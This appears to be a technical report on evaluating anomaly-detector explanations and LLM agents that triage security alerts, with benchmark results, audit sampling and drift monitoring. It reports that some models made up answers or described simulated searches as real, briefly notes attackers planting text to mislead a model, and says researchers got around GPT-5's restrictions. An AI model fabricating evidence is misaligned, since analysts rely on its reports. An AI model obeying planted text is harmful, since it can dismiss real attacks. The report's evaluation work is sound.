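Suppose the laptop's model has only two features, the number of destinations and the hour. The average score is 0.10 when both come from the background, 0.60 with only the actual number of destinations, 0.20 with only the actual hour, and 0.93 with both. Each of the two possible orders has a weight of ½:

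- Destinations: ½ × (0.60 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.93 − 0.20) = 0.615
- Hour: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.93 − 0.60) = 0.215

The shares add up to 0.83, exactly the difference between 0.10 and 0.93.

SHAP values also depend on the background sample. If the vendor takes it only from records made at 2 a.m., the hour is the same in the alert and the background, so it makes no difference to the score. The starting score is then 0.20, and the destinations receive the whole 0.73 while the hour receives nothing, even though the model and the alert haven't changed. An analyst who sees a SHAP chart therefore needs to know what the vendor compared the alert with.

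The exact calculation needs *v*(*S*) for 2ⁿ sets of features, which is about 10⁴³ sets for the 143 channels of the sodium loop. SHAP programs therefore usually estimate the shares from a sample of sets, and the estimates can vary between runs.

### Remove the named features and rescore

An explanation may not reflect what the model used. To check, a tester replaces the features listed in the explanation with ordinary values and runs the detector again. If those features mattered, the score should fall sharply. The tester should also replace some features ranked low in the explanation, which should change the score little.

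Dhanuka and Rastogi ran this test on their recorded attack. Removing the link between the web server and the command shell cut the anomaly score by 78% and ended the alert. Removing the link to the file cut the score by 52%, and removing the link to the outside address cut it by 41%. Each of these removals was also enough to end the alert. Removing two low-importance links changed the score by only 3% and 1%. The result is encouraging, but it covers one attack on one machine, and the explanation methods had searched for links that affect the model's output.

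Two numbers summarise such a test. Comprehensiveness is how far the score drops when the named features are removed, and sufficiency is how far it drops when the detector gets only those features. For the laptop, an explanation that names only the number of destinations has a high comprehensiveness of 0.93 − 0.20 = 0.73. Its sufficiency is 0.93 − 0.60 = 0.33, where lower is better. A score of 0.60 would not have raised an alert, so "too many destinations" is only part of the reason. Dhanuka and Rastogi report an average comprehensiveness of 0.82 and an average sufficiency of 0.15, but elsewhere in the paper they treat high sufficiency as good, so a buyer should ask whether higher or lower is better.

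Replacing values can also create impossible records, such as one showing that a laptop made no connections but that 96% of its connections went unanswered. The detector's training data contains no such records, so its scores for them may mean little.

A faithful explanation can still support a false alarm. In the same recording, KAIROS flagged rare but harmless maintenance activity, and the explanations correctly showed that the activity was unusual. Such an explanation helps only if the analyst recognises the maintenance job.

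### Repeat the explanation

If two analysts open the same alert and see different causes, at least one may look in the wrong place. Dhanuka and Rastogi found that slightly different starting values could make an explanation method select different links, especially when several paths in the graph carried the same information. One of their methods therefore averages over many possible explanations. It also estimates how uncertain each link's importance is, but the reports for analysts don't include that estimate.

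A buyer can ask the vendor to explain the same 50 alerts 20 times each, with different random seeds, and count how often the top feature stays the same. The buyer can also test tiny changes to the input, since saliency maps can react strongly to them. Averaging more samples usually makes an unstable method steadier but slower. A method that identifies the same wrong sensor every time would still pass these tests, so the buyer also needs evidence that the explanations are correct.

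### Does it point to the right sensor?

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) reports the main test of this kind on industrial data. Earlier studies had promising results but covered few attacks. One examined ten of the 32 attacks in the dataset from the SWaT water treatment testbed and traced eight to the right location. Another examined only two attacks.

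Fung and colleagues used 156 manipulations of single sensors or actuators, 67 from real attacks on SWaT and WADI and 89 from the Tennessee Eastman simulation. They trained five detectors. Two of them, an auto-regressive model (AR) and PASAD, are statistical methods that model each sensor separately. The other three, a CNN and two recurrent networks (a GRU and an LSTM), are neural networks that predict the next readings from the previous 50.

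When a detector first flagged an attack, the researchers ranked all sensors and actuators by error and recorded the rank of the one the attacker had manipulated.

| Detector | Ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| CNN | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM | 24% | 55% | 66% |

The best detector ranked the right device first in only 39% of the attacks it caught. The reported percentages exclude missed attacks, and the paper's text and table give different counts of the attacks PASAD and the GRU detected. The neural networks' lists are still far better than chance. In a plant with 51 sensors and actuators, a random list of five would include the right one about 10% of the time.

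Fung and colleagues then tried eight more elaborate attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME, LEMNA and saliency maps, and tested the best three on the attack data. They scored each method by the manipulated device's average position in the ranked list, as a fraction of the list's length, so lower is better. Ranking by error scored 0.14 to 0.19 across the three neural networks. SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps scored 0.19 to 0.26 at the same moment, so the extra computation made the lists worse.

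Timing caused much of the trouble. In one SWaT attack, the attacker raised a chemical sensor's reading, which shut down part of the plant. The detector reacted more than 100 seconds later, when many other readings had already departed from their expected values. When an alert comes very early, the problem is that most of the 50 readings the model uses still date from before the attack.

When the researchers used readings that began exactly at the start of the attack, LEMNA's average position improved from 0.25 to 0.11 for the CNN and from 0.24 to 0.08 for the GRU. With this timing, LEMNA did about as well on attacks that the detector had missed. Nobody knows the starting time during a live attack, but engineers can often work it out later from the plant's stored readings, so these methods may be more useful for investigating attacks afterwards than in the control room.

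With the same timing, ranking by error worked better for sensors than for actuators. The attribution methods did best on actuators with a continuous range and poorly on those that are only on or off. Every method did worse on small manipulations. A weighted combination of error, saliency map and LEMNA beat each method alone, and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alert. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they tested the combination on, so the improvement may be smaller at a new plant.

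They also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate the usefulness of such lists from 1 to 5. A list of ten devices that omitted the right one 5% of the time scored 4.29, and a list of two that omitted it 20% of the time scored 2.86. A list of all 34 devices in the example, which never omitted the right one, scored 2.43. Seven people are too few to set a standard, but their ratings suggest that naming a single device is the wrong goal for a control room.

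*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) also describes LIME, SHAP and LEMNA as impractical for large water systems, because they score features individually and miss how sensors and actuators affect each other. It proposes a method based on those interactions. The paper supports the diagnosis above but doesn't replicate the percentages.

An operator can get its own figures from the acceptance test in the previous section. The tester already knows which channel each disturbance changed, and only has to record that channel's rank when the alarm sounds and again half a minute later. The disturbances staged on the running plant are the most useful for this, because a change added to a recording has no side effects on other channels that could distort the ranking.

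### Do people decide better?

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI system's advice on alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four per explanation style, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

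One style was a confidence bar. Another was a rationale of two or three sentences, which a language model wrote to a fixed template. The counterfactual style described what would have changed the advice. For example, the alert would have had a lower priority if its source address had not been on a threat list. The hybrid showed a confidence bar and let participants open a rationale beneath it.

| | Confidence bar | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
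|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid and counterfactual explanations led to more correct decisions than the bar or the rationale alone. The four-point difference between the hybrid and the counterfactual was not statistically significant. The counterfactual took only a few seconds more per alert, but participants found it much more demanding, which could matter over a full shift.

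The study cannot show that explanations help, because nobody judged alerts without one. Each style was tested on only 96 decisions, and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. Participants took about 20 seconds per alert, compared with the ten minutes assumed earlier for a first check, so the task was closer to reading an alert than investigating it. The paper's "trust calibration" score, which came from a questionnaire about trust in automation, was 54 for the bar and 78 for the hybrid. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

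Rastogi and colleagues' larger study recorded opinions but did not measure decisions, and it recruited some participants through personal referrals. Participants said they would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, which is a reason to be wary of treating satisfaction surveys as proof that an explanation works.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. An analyst may accept a wrong verdict, or assume that nothing is wrong because no alert has appeared. Vendors and researchers often propose explanations as a remedy, since an analyst who sees the reasons for a verdict can notice bad ones.

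The evidence for this is mixed, and *Beyond the Black Box*, a theoretical study of how people work with AI, reaches the same conclusion. In Rajhans's study, written rationales were quick to read, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans still recommends them as the main explanation for junior staff, with a counterfactual available on request. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite earlier work in which people overtrusted models that only looked interpretable.

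Explanations also take attention. In Singh and Mulgund's *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, the professionals' attention moved from the original signal to the explanation, and their mental effort shifted but did not disappear. An analyst who spends time judging whether a rationale sounds right may have less time to check the logs.

Explanations can raise analysts' overall accuracy while also leading them to accept more wrong verdicts. Suppose an AI assistant gives a verdict on 100 alerts and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, analysts accept 70 of the 80 correct verdicts and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. They reject the other 12 wrong verdicts, so they decide correctly 70 + 12 = 82 times. With explanations, they accept 78 correct verdicts and 14 wrong ones, and decide correctly 78 + 6 = 84 times. Their accuracy rises by two percentage points, but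 they now accept 70% of the wrong verdicts instead of 40%.

Rajhans gives one accuracy figure per style, so the results don't show whether this happened. An operator's own trial should compare the same kinds of alerts with and without explanations, include plenty of wrong verdicts, and report their acceptance rate separately. It should also include attacks that the detector missed, because explanations can't help when there is no alert.

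### Confidence scores shown to analysts

A confidence score is the easiest thing to display beside an alert, but in Rajhans's study it led to the fewest correct decisions. When participants saw only a confidence bar, 42% said they glanced at it but rarely looked into the details. One manager whom Rastogi and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how the system calculated such a score, for instance which logs or past incidents a confidence of 92% was based on.

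An analyst may also mistake a raw score for the probability of an attack. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated the possible consequences. One analyst saw uncalibrated scores and escalated only alerts above 0.7. The other saw calibrated probabilities and escalated alerts above 1/11, the cost-based threshold from the earlier example. The second analyst missed fewer attacks and had far lower total costs.

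The "analysts", however, were fixed rules rather than people, and a much lower threshold will reduce misses whatever the screen looks like. The second version also labelled probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 as highly uncertain and always escalated them, but the label never changed a decision because these probabilities were already above the 1/11 threshold.

A more useful display would show the site's own record for similar alerts, such as "of the last 200 alerts like this one, 4 were attacks". An analyst can understand that without knowing how the model works. This display requires the operator to keep reliable verdicts on past alerts, and even then a rare kind of attack may have no record.

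### Interpretable models or explained ones

Some researchers would avoid the problem by using detectors whose logic people can read directly. With a rule, a short decision tree or a physical equation, the explanation is the calculation itself, so nobody has to test whether it reflects the model. Fung and colleagues note that a sufficiently detailed rule can show staff what went wrong when readings break it, and that a detector built on physical equations is less likely to need attributions. These detectors require engineering effort and a thorough knowledge of the process. If a site has thousands of interacting rules, there may also be nobody who understands the whole set.

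Supporters of opaque models expect them to detect more. Subhash Lakshminarayana of the University of Warwick, quoted in Communications of the ACM, considers it inevitable that machine learning will replace model-based methods in industrial anomaly detection because it is better at finding abnormal patterns. But he sees the lack of explanations as a major barrier and supports adding them so that power-grid staff can use the results.

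That argument depends on the opaque model performing better. On the sodium loop, PCA and other classical methods flagged far more disturbed samples than the neural networks did, and PCA also gives an error for each sensor. But on network traffic, the random forest caught the most unseen attacks in Zaro's test, and nobody can read its hundreds of trees as a single rule.

Some designs lie in between. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* describes a model that learns only relations that match real physical and logical connections in the plant. The project reports that the model detects anomalies about as well as the best existing methods. If that holds at other plants, staff could follow an anomaly along pipes and control loops they already know.

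The acceptance test already compares an AI detector with PCA, and a buyer can add other interpretable detectors to the same trial. If the opaque AI detector catches dangerous attacks that the others miss, it may be worth having even with imperfect explanations. Plant staff would still need an independent reading or a process engineer's judgement before acting on its alerts, because CISA and its partners doubt that explanation tools are sufficient for OT.

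## Language models that sort and investigate alerts

When a detector doesn't explain an alert well enough, an analyst has to search the logs for the missing evidence. Language models can now do some of this searching, write up what they find and recommend a verdict, and some systems also close the alert. This could save a security team a lot of routine work, but a wrong verdict can also cause a correct alert to be dismissed.

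### From alert to verdict

For the laptop that contacted 400 machines at 2:10 a.m., such a system might work as follows:

1. Software gives the model the alert, its instructions and a list of tools, such as a search of the SIEM platform.
2. The model writes a search request, for instance for every program that started on the laptop between 2:00 and 2:15. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the records.
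3. The model chooses the next search based on the result. If an unfamiliar program started at 2:07, it might look that program up in a malware database and then check who signed in at 2:08. It continues until it reaches a verdict or a limit on the number of searches.
4. It writes the verdict and a short summary of the evidence.
5. The system closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst. Some organisations require a person to approve each closure.

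Systems that work in such a loop are agents. A detector that only scores events applies the same function to the same features every time, while an agent's verdict depends on which searches it chooses to run. An agent can also close a correct alert before an analyst sees it, which a detector cannot do. If a detector flags 95% of attacks and the agent closes 40% of those alerts, only 57% of attacks reach an analyst.

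### New kinds of error

Closing an alert about a real attack is the most serious error, because nobody may look at it again. An agent can also invent evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) had 11 models investigate 25 training incidents and answer 229 questions about them. Some models made up answers or described simulated results as if they had run a real search.

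Newer models made fewer errors, but their errors were harder to notice. GPT-4o failed on 45.4% of the questions, and in more than half of those failures it gave up. GPT-5 failed on 19.3%, but about three-quarters of its failures were confident wrong answers. An analyst who sees that a model has given up can take over, but nothing in a confident wrong answer shows the analyst that this is needed.

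An agent may also reach different verdicts on the same alert. Jajodia and colleagues ran two models three times on each task, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. The results still varied, because the models didn't always use the same commands and one wrong command could change everything that followed.

Attackers can also mislead a model by placing text in the data it reads, and Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how well models resist this.

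### Benchmark scores and newer models

For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight attacks on a fictional company and collected its activity in 57 log tables. Agents had to answer 589 questions by querying the tables, without knowing beforehand how they were organised. In one example, an agent found a user's ID in the sign-in logs, searched two sets of e-mail records, and used a message ID from them to find the account it needed.

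Microsoft (2025) reported in October that new models came close to, but did not surpass, the 56.3% that GPT-4o had reached with elaborate prompting methods. The comparison favored the older methods, because GPT-4o had up to three attempts per question and was told when an attempt had failed, a signal analysts don't get. Two newer models have since passed 56.3% without such help. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues report 58.2% for GPT-5.1 and 60.6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

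Because the benchmark gives partial credit, a score of 0.606 doesn't mean that the model solved 61% of the questions. A wrong final answer earns 0.4 points if it includes the second-to-last step of the solution, and less for earlier steps. Scores also depend on reasoning effort. According to SC Media, GPT-5 scored 56.2% on high and 37.5% on low, so a buyer needs to know which setting the vendor's price includes.

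The agents also depended on existing detectors. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables, and rose to 0.459 when they kept only those tables. An agent may therefore do worst on attacks that no detector has flagged.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every question correctly in 4 of Jajodia and colleagues' 25 incidents, and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 8. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 82% of questions correctly on average, but an incident has about nine questions, so it usually got at least one wrong.

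Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) tested models in *CyberSOCEval* with multiple-choice questions, counting an answer as correct only if the model chose every correct option and no others. Models scored 23–34% on reports of malware behaviour and 43–53% on threat reports, while random guessing would have scored below 2% on both. These results predate tests of Claude 4 and GPT-5, so they are weak evidence about current models. Deason and colleagues corrected the malware scores after a Microsoft team found a bug in their code. They also warn against using any of the scores to predict accuracy in practice.

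### Why agents closed real attacks

These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can work out what happened in a known attack. A tier 1 analyst first has to decide whether there was an attack. Jajodia and colleagues tested an agent on this decision with 135 alerts and report strong overall performance, but they gave the agent a file containing the relevant traffic. One of their two alert sets had only five real attacks, so missing one would lower the detection rate on that set by 20 percentage points.

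Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, made the agents find the evidence themselves. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM platform and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. They tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The simplest made up to three searches and gave a verdict. The others searched for longer, took a majority vote over three investigations, or reviewed their own verdicts.

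The simplest design did best but still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70.2%. Majority voting closed 54.2%, because a vote can't correct an error that most of the runs share.

Many wrong closures followed searches that found nothing. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Some alerts may have been harder to investigate, but an empty result is still weak evidence that an alert is harmless, because the agent may have searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

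Self-review did more harm than good. One design changed 95 verdicts on review, correcting 16 and spoiling 79. Another corrected 25 and spoiled 132.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed their own system, which uses three models. The first investigates the alert, commits to a verdict and cites records to support it. The second, which isn't given the first model's reasoning, challenges the verdict. The third decides, and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This system closed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts and escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

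If those rates held on the example network, with its 1,000 false and 19 real alerts a day, analysts would receive about 12 false and 18 real alerts. Their first checks would take a combined five hours or so a day instead of 170. The simplest design would close nearly eight of the 19 real alerts.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that the rates would hold. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have beaten the new design. The new design closed four of the other five attack alerts. The researchers had also refined its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. The new design escalated 19 of 20 attack alerts from a second recording, but that is a small sample.

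The debate between models may also matter less than it appears. The third model overturned 31 verdicts, all correctly, but all were false escalations, so its review did not recover any attack alerts that had been wrongly dismissed. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating model alone had an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full design, and used less than a fifth as much text. The difference in F1 was not statistically significant. The choice of model mattered far more. With the same design, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that operators can run on their own computers, matched GPT-4.1 on this subset, while Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.098.

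The 40.4% figure is a share of alerts, not attacks. The simplest design escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from one scan and 47 of the 94 from another, so analysts would have learned of both scans. Wrongly closing an alert does the most harm when the attack triggers only one or two.

### Claims about time saved

Few studies have measured what happens when working analysts use these systems. Ndichu and colleagues found that most research on alert screening relies on benchmarks or simulations. They list a randomised trial of Microsoft Security Copilot, but rank it with evidence from vendors and preprints, below peer-reviewed field studies.

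Deason and colleagues cite a 2024 laboratory study by Oniagbi in which a language model sped up initial checks and reduced analysts' mental effort. The model worked better as an assistant than on its own. Several analysts in Rajhans's study hesitated to trust rationales in free-form prose.

Some published tests are too small to support any claim. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype that judged all six invented alerts correctly and cut the simulated handling time from 7.5 to 6.0 minutes. With only six alerts, the true accuracy could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence.

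Operators should test a vendor's figure for minutes saved per alert. They should include the time analysts spend checking summaries, reopening alerts and auditing closures. They should also report wrong verdicts, since a system could save the most time by closing every alert.

### How many closures to audit

Analysts see the alerts that an agent escalates, so they can find false escalations in their normal work. To find alerts that the agent wrongly closed, the operator has to draw a random sample of closed alerts and have someone investigate each one again. That person should reach a verdict before reading the agent's summary, because the summary might influence the verdict.

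The 3/*n* rule for false alerts also works for closures. If an auditor checks 300 closures and finds no missed attack, the share of closures that are wrong is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the agent closes 10,000 alerts a day, that still allows up to 100 missed attack alerts a day. A tighter bound requires a much larger sample:

| Upper bound on wrong closures | Sample needed if it contains no missed attack | Sample needed if it contains one | Misses still possible per 10,000 closures |
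|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 1 |

At ten minutes per closure, the first sample takes 50 hours to check, or about seven hours a day for a week, and the sample of 3,000 takes 500 hours. The sample of 30,000 would require checking every closure made over three days. These bounds also assume that auditors recognise every missed attack. If they recognise only 80%, a bound of 1% becomes 1.25%.

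An agent that misses many attacks can still pass an audit of the alerts it closed, because real attacks are rare. Suppose that 20 of the day's alerts come from attacks and the agent closes ten of them. Only about 0.1% of its 10,000 closures are then wrong, and a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of the ten.

The operator therefore also needs to add alerts from known attacks to the queue and count how many the agent closes. If the agent escalates all of 60 unrelated test attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that it wrongly closes fewer than about 5% of alerts from attacks of that kind.

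Auditors can also take a separate sample of the riskiest closures. Across the five common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 211 of those (18%) were attack alerts. Auditors who start with such closures will find errors sooner, but they must report the results separately because this sample doesn't represent all closures.

### Does the summary match the logs?

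A language model can judge an alert correctly and still summarize it incorrectly. If it rightly escalates an alert but wrongly reports that a laptop's owner signed in from abroad, the analyst may block the wrong account.

A tester checks a summary by splitting it into single claims. For example, "An unknown program started at 2:07 and contacted 400 machines" makes at least three claims: the program was unknown, it started at 2:07, and it contacted 400 machines. Each claim should cite a log entry. Software can check that the entry exists and contains the stated time or number. A person has to judge whether the entry supports the claim and whether the summary leaves out contrary evidence.

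Claims that something did not happen need different evidence. To support a claim that there were no failed sign-ins, the summary should cite the search itself, with the machine, period and log source, and show whether the search ran properly. Tsegai and colleagues' system records empty and failed searches separately for this reason.

A small error rate per claim can produce a much larger error rate per summary. If 2% of claims are unsupported and each summary contains 12 claims, about 22% of summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim, assuming that the errors are independent. Vendors should therefore report both rates.

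### A test plan

An operator can combine these checks in a trial before it lets an agent close anything:

1. **Choose incidents that the model cannot have read about.** Jajodia and colleagues renamed files and reworded descriptions, and also tested some models on challenges published after their training data ended. An operator's own unpublished incidents and exercises are better still, provided that the vendor hasn't trained on them.
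2. **Replay only what was known at the time.** The agent must not see later logs, analysts' notes or the closed ticket, since any of these could give away the answer.
3. **Add harmless alerts and a simple baseline.** The harmless alerts should include ones that look suspicious, such as the nightly inventory run. A few fixed rules, tested on the same alerts, show whether the agent adds anything.
4. **Run every alert ten times with the settings planned for daily use.** The report should give the share of alerts with mixed verdicts. Ten runs of one alert show how stable the agent is, but they still count as one test case.
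5. **Score the two errors separately.** The rate of wrong closures is the share of attack alerts that the agent closes, and the rate of wrong escalations is the share of harmless alerts that it escalates. The tester should also count whole attacks for which the agent closed every alert.
6. **Count refusals and unfinished investigations.** GPT-5 stopped with policy errors on some of Jajodia and colleagues' tasks until the researchers got around its restrictions. In daily use, such alerts should go to an analyst.
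7. **Check the summaries** claim by claim, including those with correct verdicts.
8. **Run the agent alongside the analysts for several weeks.** It records its verdicts without closing anything, and analysts judge the same alerts without seeing them.

The overall share of correct closures is a poor measure of how well a system sorts alerts. Tsegai and colleagues report that 99.3% of the alerts their system closed were harmless, but a program that closed every alert on the example network would be right 98.1% of the time.

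The results also apply only to the kinds of alert that included real attacks in the test. In Tsegai and colleagues' main test, all 433 alerts about successful mail sign-ins were harmless. Closing them correctly is no evidence that the agent would notice an intruder signing in with a stolen password, so a person should keep checking such alerts until a test has included real attacks among them.

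## Tracking a detector's performance after deployment

A detector that passed its tests before purchase can get much worse within weeks. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an 18-week trial of anomaly detectors on the logs of more than 20 devices at a Chinese power-grid company. On one device, false alerts rose from 45 in the first week to 1,027 in the ninth. On another, they rose from 68 to 3,071. The researchers could count false alerts because the company's analysts labelled every alert, but they had no list of real attacks, so they couldn't tell whether the detectors had also begun to miss more of them. Most operators have the same problem, because their staff examine only the events that raised an alert.

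### Four causes of decline

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, and says it affects both attacks and normal activity. Changes in equipment and in the model can have similar effects, but each cause needs a different remedy.

Normal activity on the first of the two power-grid devices changed sharply, both in the number of users and in their use of a file-transfer service. Such changes can reverse. In sign-in records from a US national laboratory, Han and colleagues found a user who connected to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. A detector retrained on the third week would have learned a pattern that had disappeared by the fifth.

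Attacks change because attackers try to avoid detection. Some malware generates long lists of domain names, one of which leads to its controller, and detectors try to recognise these names. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) trained three existing models on each year's names from 2017 onwards and tested them on later years up to 2025. The models missed more malicious names as they aged, and those trained on 2023 data got worse within a year or two. The models also flagged more harmless names, because legitimate naming habits changed too. Lee and colleagues' own model wrongly flagged "jgpnis", which stands for the city transport service of Niš in Serbia. The malicious names came from running the malware's algorithms, not from network traffic, so error rates on a real network could differ.

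A software update changed the order in which services started on the second power-grid device after a reboot, and the detector flagged the new order as suspicious. A replaced sensor, a changed unit or a new log format can also cause false alarms.

The vendor may also change the model, the threshold or the software that computes the features. If the detector runs as an online service, the vendor can make these changes without any action by the operator.

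An operator can separate these causes with a few standing checks:

| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activity changed | More false alerts, often from one group of users or machines | Ask the people responsible for those machines what changed |
| Attacks changed | Often none | Test newer attack methods alongside old ones |
| Sensors or software changed | A feature jumps or disappears on a particular date | Compare it with a second source, such as a firewall's own connection count |
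| Vendor changed the model | Old events receive new scores | Rescore a stored file of past events |

For the last check, the operator stores perhaps 10,000 past events with their scores and runs the events through the detector every day. The events stay the same, so a change in their scores points to a change in the model or its software. If the detector also uses earlier events to judge each new one, the operator has to store those too.

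### Why steady precision can hide missed attacks

The clearest evidence that a detector can miss more attacks over time without anyone noticing comes from malware detection. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that published scores for detectors of malicious Android apps were too high, partly because researchers had mixed old and new apps in training and testing. For a realistic test, it proposed that all training data be older than the test data, that harmless and malicious test samples come from the same period, and that malware be about as common in the test as in real use.

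Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps, about 10% of them malicious. They trained two detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them, without retraining, on apps from each month from 2015 to 2018. The detectors were Drebin, which adds up weighted features, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features.

To summarise the monthly results, they used the area under time, or AUT. If *P*ₖ is the score in month *k* and there are *N* months,

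AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ (*P*ₖ + *P*ₖ₊₁)/2

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. For example, monthly detection rates of 90%, 80%, 70% and 40% give pairwise averages of 85%, 75% and 55%, and an AUT of about 72%.

Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84 when old and new apps were mixed. In the time-ordered test, their AUTs for F1 over 48 months were 0.50 and 0.49. A single AUT can hide a lot of variation. Drebin's F1 in three-month windows started at 0.75, fell to 0.31 in the third year, recovered to 0.55 and ended at 0.14.

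During the first two years, precision stayed stable while the detection rate fell. Drebin's AUT over that period was 0.85 for precision but 0.49 for the detection rate. Drebin raised 596 false alerts and missed 3,716 malicious apps. An operator who judged it by its alerts would have thought it was reliable, because about 85% of them were correct.

The apps are old, and Kan and colleagues excluded those that only one to three antivirus programs flagged as malicious. These borderline apps are probably harder to classify, so the results may be optimistic. Network data shows a similar pattern. In *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable*, the random forest that recognised none of the seven new attack families still had a false-positive rate of only 0.11%.

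More recent work on network traffic also reports large declines. In *Cross-Dataset Temporal and Semantic Generalization of Intrusion Detection Models*, Elangovan, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models on office traffic from 2017 and tested them on traffic from internet-connected devices recorded in 2023 and 2024. F1 fell by 0.20 to 0.27. Some of that drop must come from the different kind of network, so it doesn't show how quickly a detector's performance declines on a single network.

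### Injected test attacks

The most direct way to estimate misses is to stage harmless attacks on a schedule and count how many raise an alert. For example, the security team's laptop might scan 400 machines at 2:10 a.m. The activity should pass through the real sensors, because a test that feeds records straight to the model won't reveal a broken sensor. If the analysts aren't warned, the test also shows whether they recognise the alert. One manager needs a list of the tests so that nobody shuts down real equipment in response. In a plant, software can add a simulated disturbance to a copy of the sensor readings that only the detector receives, so the controllers never act on it.

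Suppose an operator runs 60 such tests in a quarter and the detector catches 51, or 85%. The true rate for attacks of this kind could be higher or lower, because 60 tests are a small sample. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tests and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 74% to 92%.

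If the detector catches 48 of 60 in the next quarter, its observed rate has fallen from 85% to 80%, with an interval of about 68% to 88%. The two intervals overlap so much that the fall could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting a true fall of this size, the operator would need about 900 tests per quarter, or ten a day. With 60 tests per quarter, the operator would have the same probability of detecting a fall only if the true rate dropped to about 63%.

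Repeating the same tests each quarter makes it easier to detect a change in performance with only a few tests. Suppose the detector misses six attacks that it caught last quarter and catches none that it missed before. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The operator can then examine those six attacks. But a fixed set of tests becomes predictable, and the vendor may tune the product to it. Some of the tests should therefore be new each quarter, with their results counted separately.

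The 85% also depends on which attacks the operator chose. If 50 of the 60 tests are scans, the figure is weak evidence of how well the detector catches attacks that use stolen passwords. Dividing the tests equally among six attack families gives only ten per family. Even if the detector catches all ten in one family, its true detection rate for that family could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

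### Other ways to find missed attacks

An operator can also examine a random sample of events that raised no alert, much as it audits alerts that a language model has closed. Missed attacks are rare, so this has the same difficulty. On the example network, a detector that catches 95% of attacks misses one malicious event a day, but an operator that found no attacks in a sample of 3,000 events without alerts could not rule out about 1,000 missed malicious events a day.

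Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds more missed attacks for the same effort. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and 10,000 events in a month score between 0.80 and 0.90. Staff examine a random 500 of them and find two attacks. Each examined event represents 20, so they estimate 40 missed attack events in that range, although an estimate based on only two attacks is very rough. At ten minutes per event, the work takes about 83 hours. This sample won't reveal attacks that the detector scores as completely ordinary, so staff should also take a smaller random sample from the lower scores.

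A red team, a friendly team that attacks the system to test it, can find weaknesses that neither method finds. It can combine several unremarkable steps and change its approach when something fails. The team should record the time of every action so that the operator can match actions to alerts. If 9 of 25 actions raised an alert, 36% is a poor estimate of the detection rate because the actions belong to one campaign and depend on each other. It is more useful to know whether the operator noticed the team before it reached its goal, and how long it took to notice.

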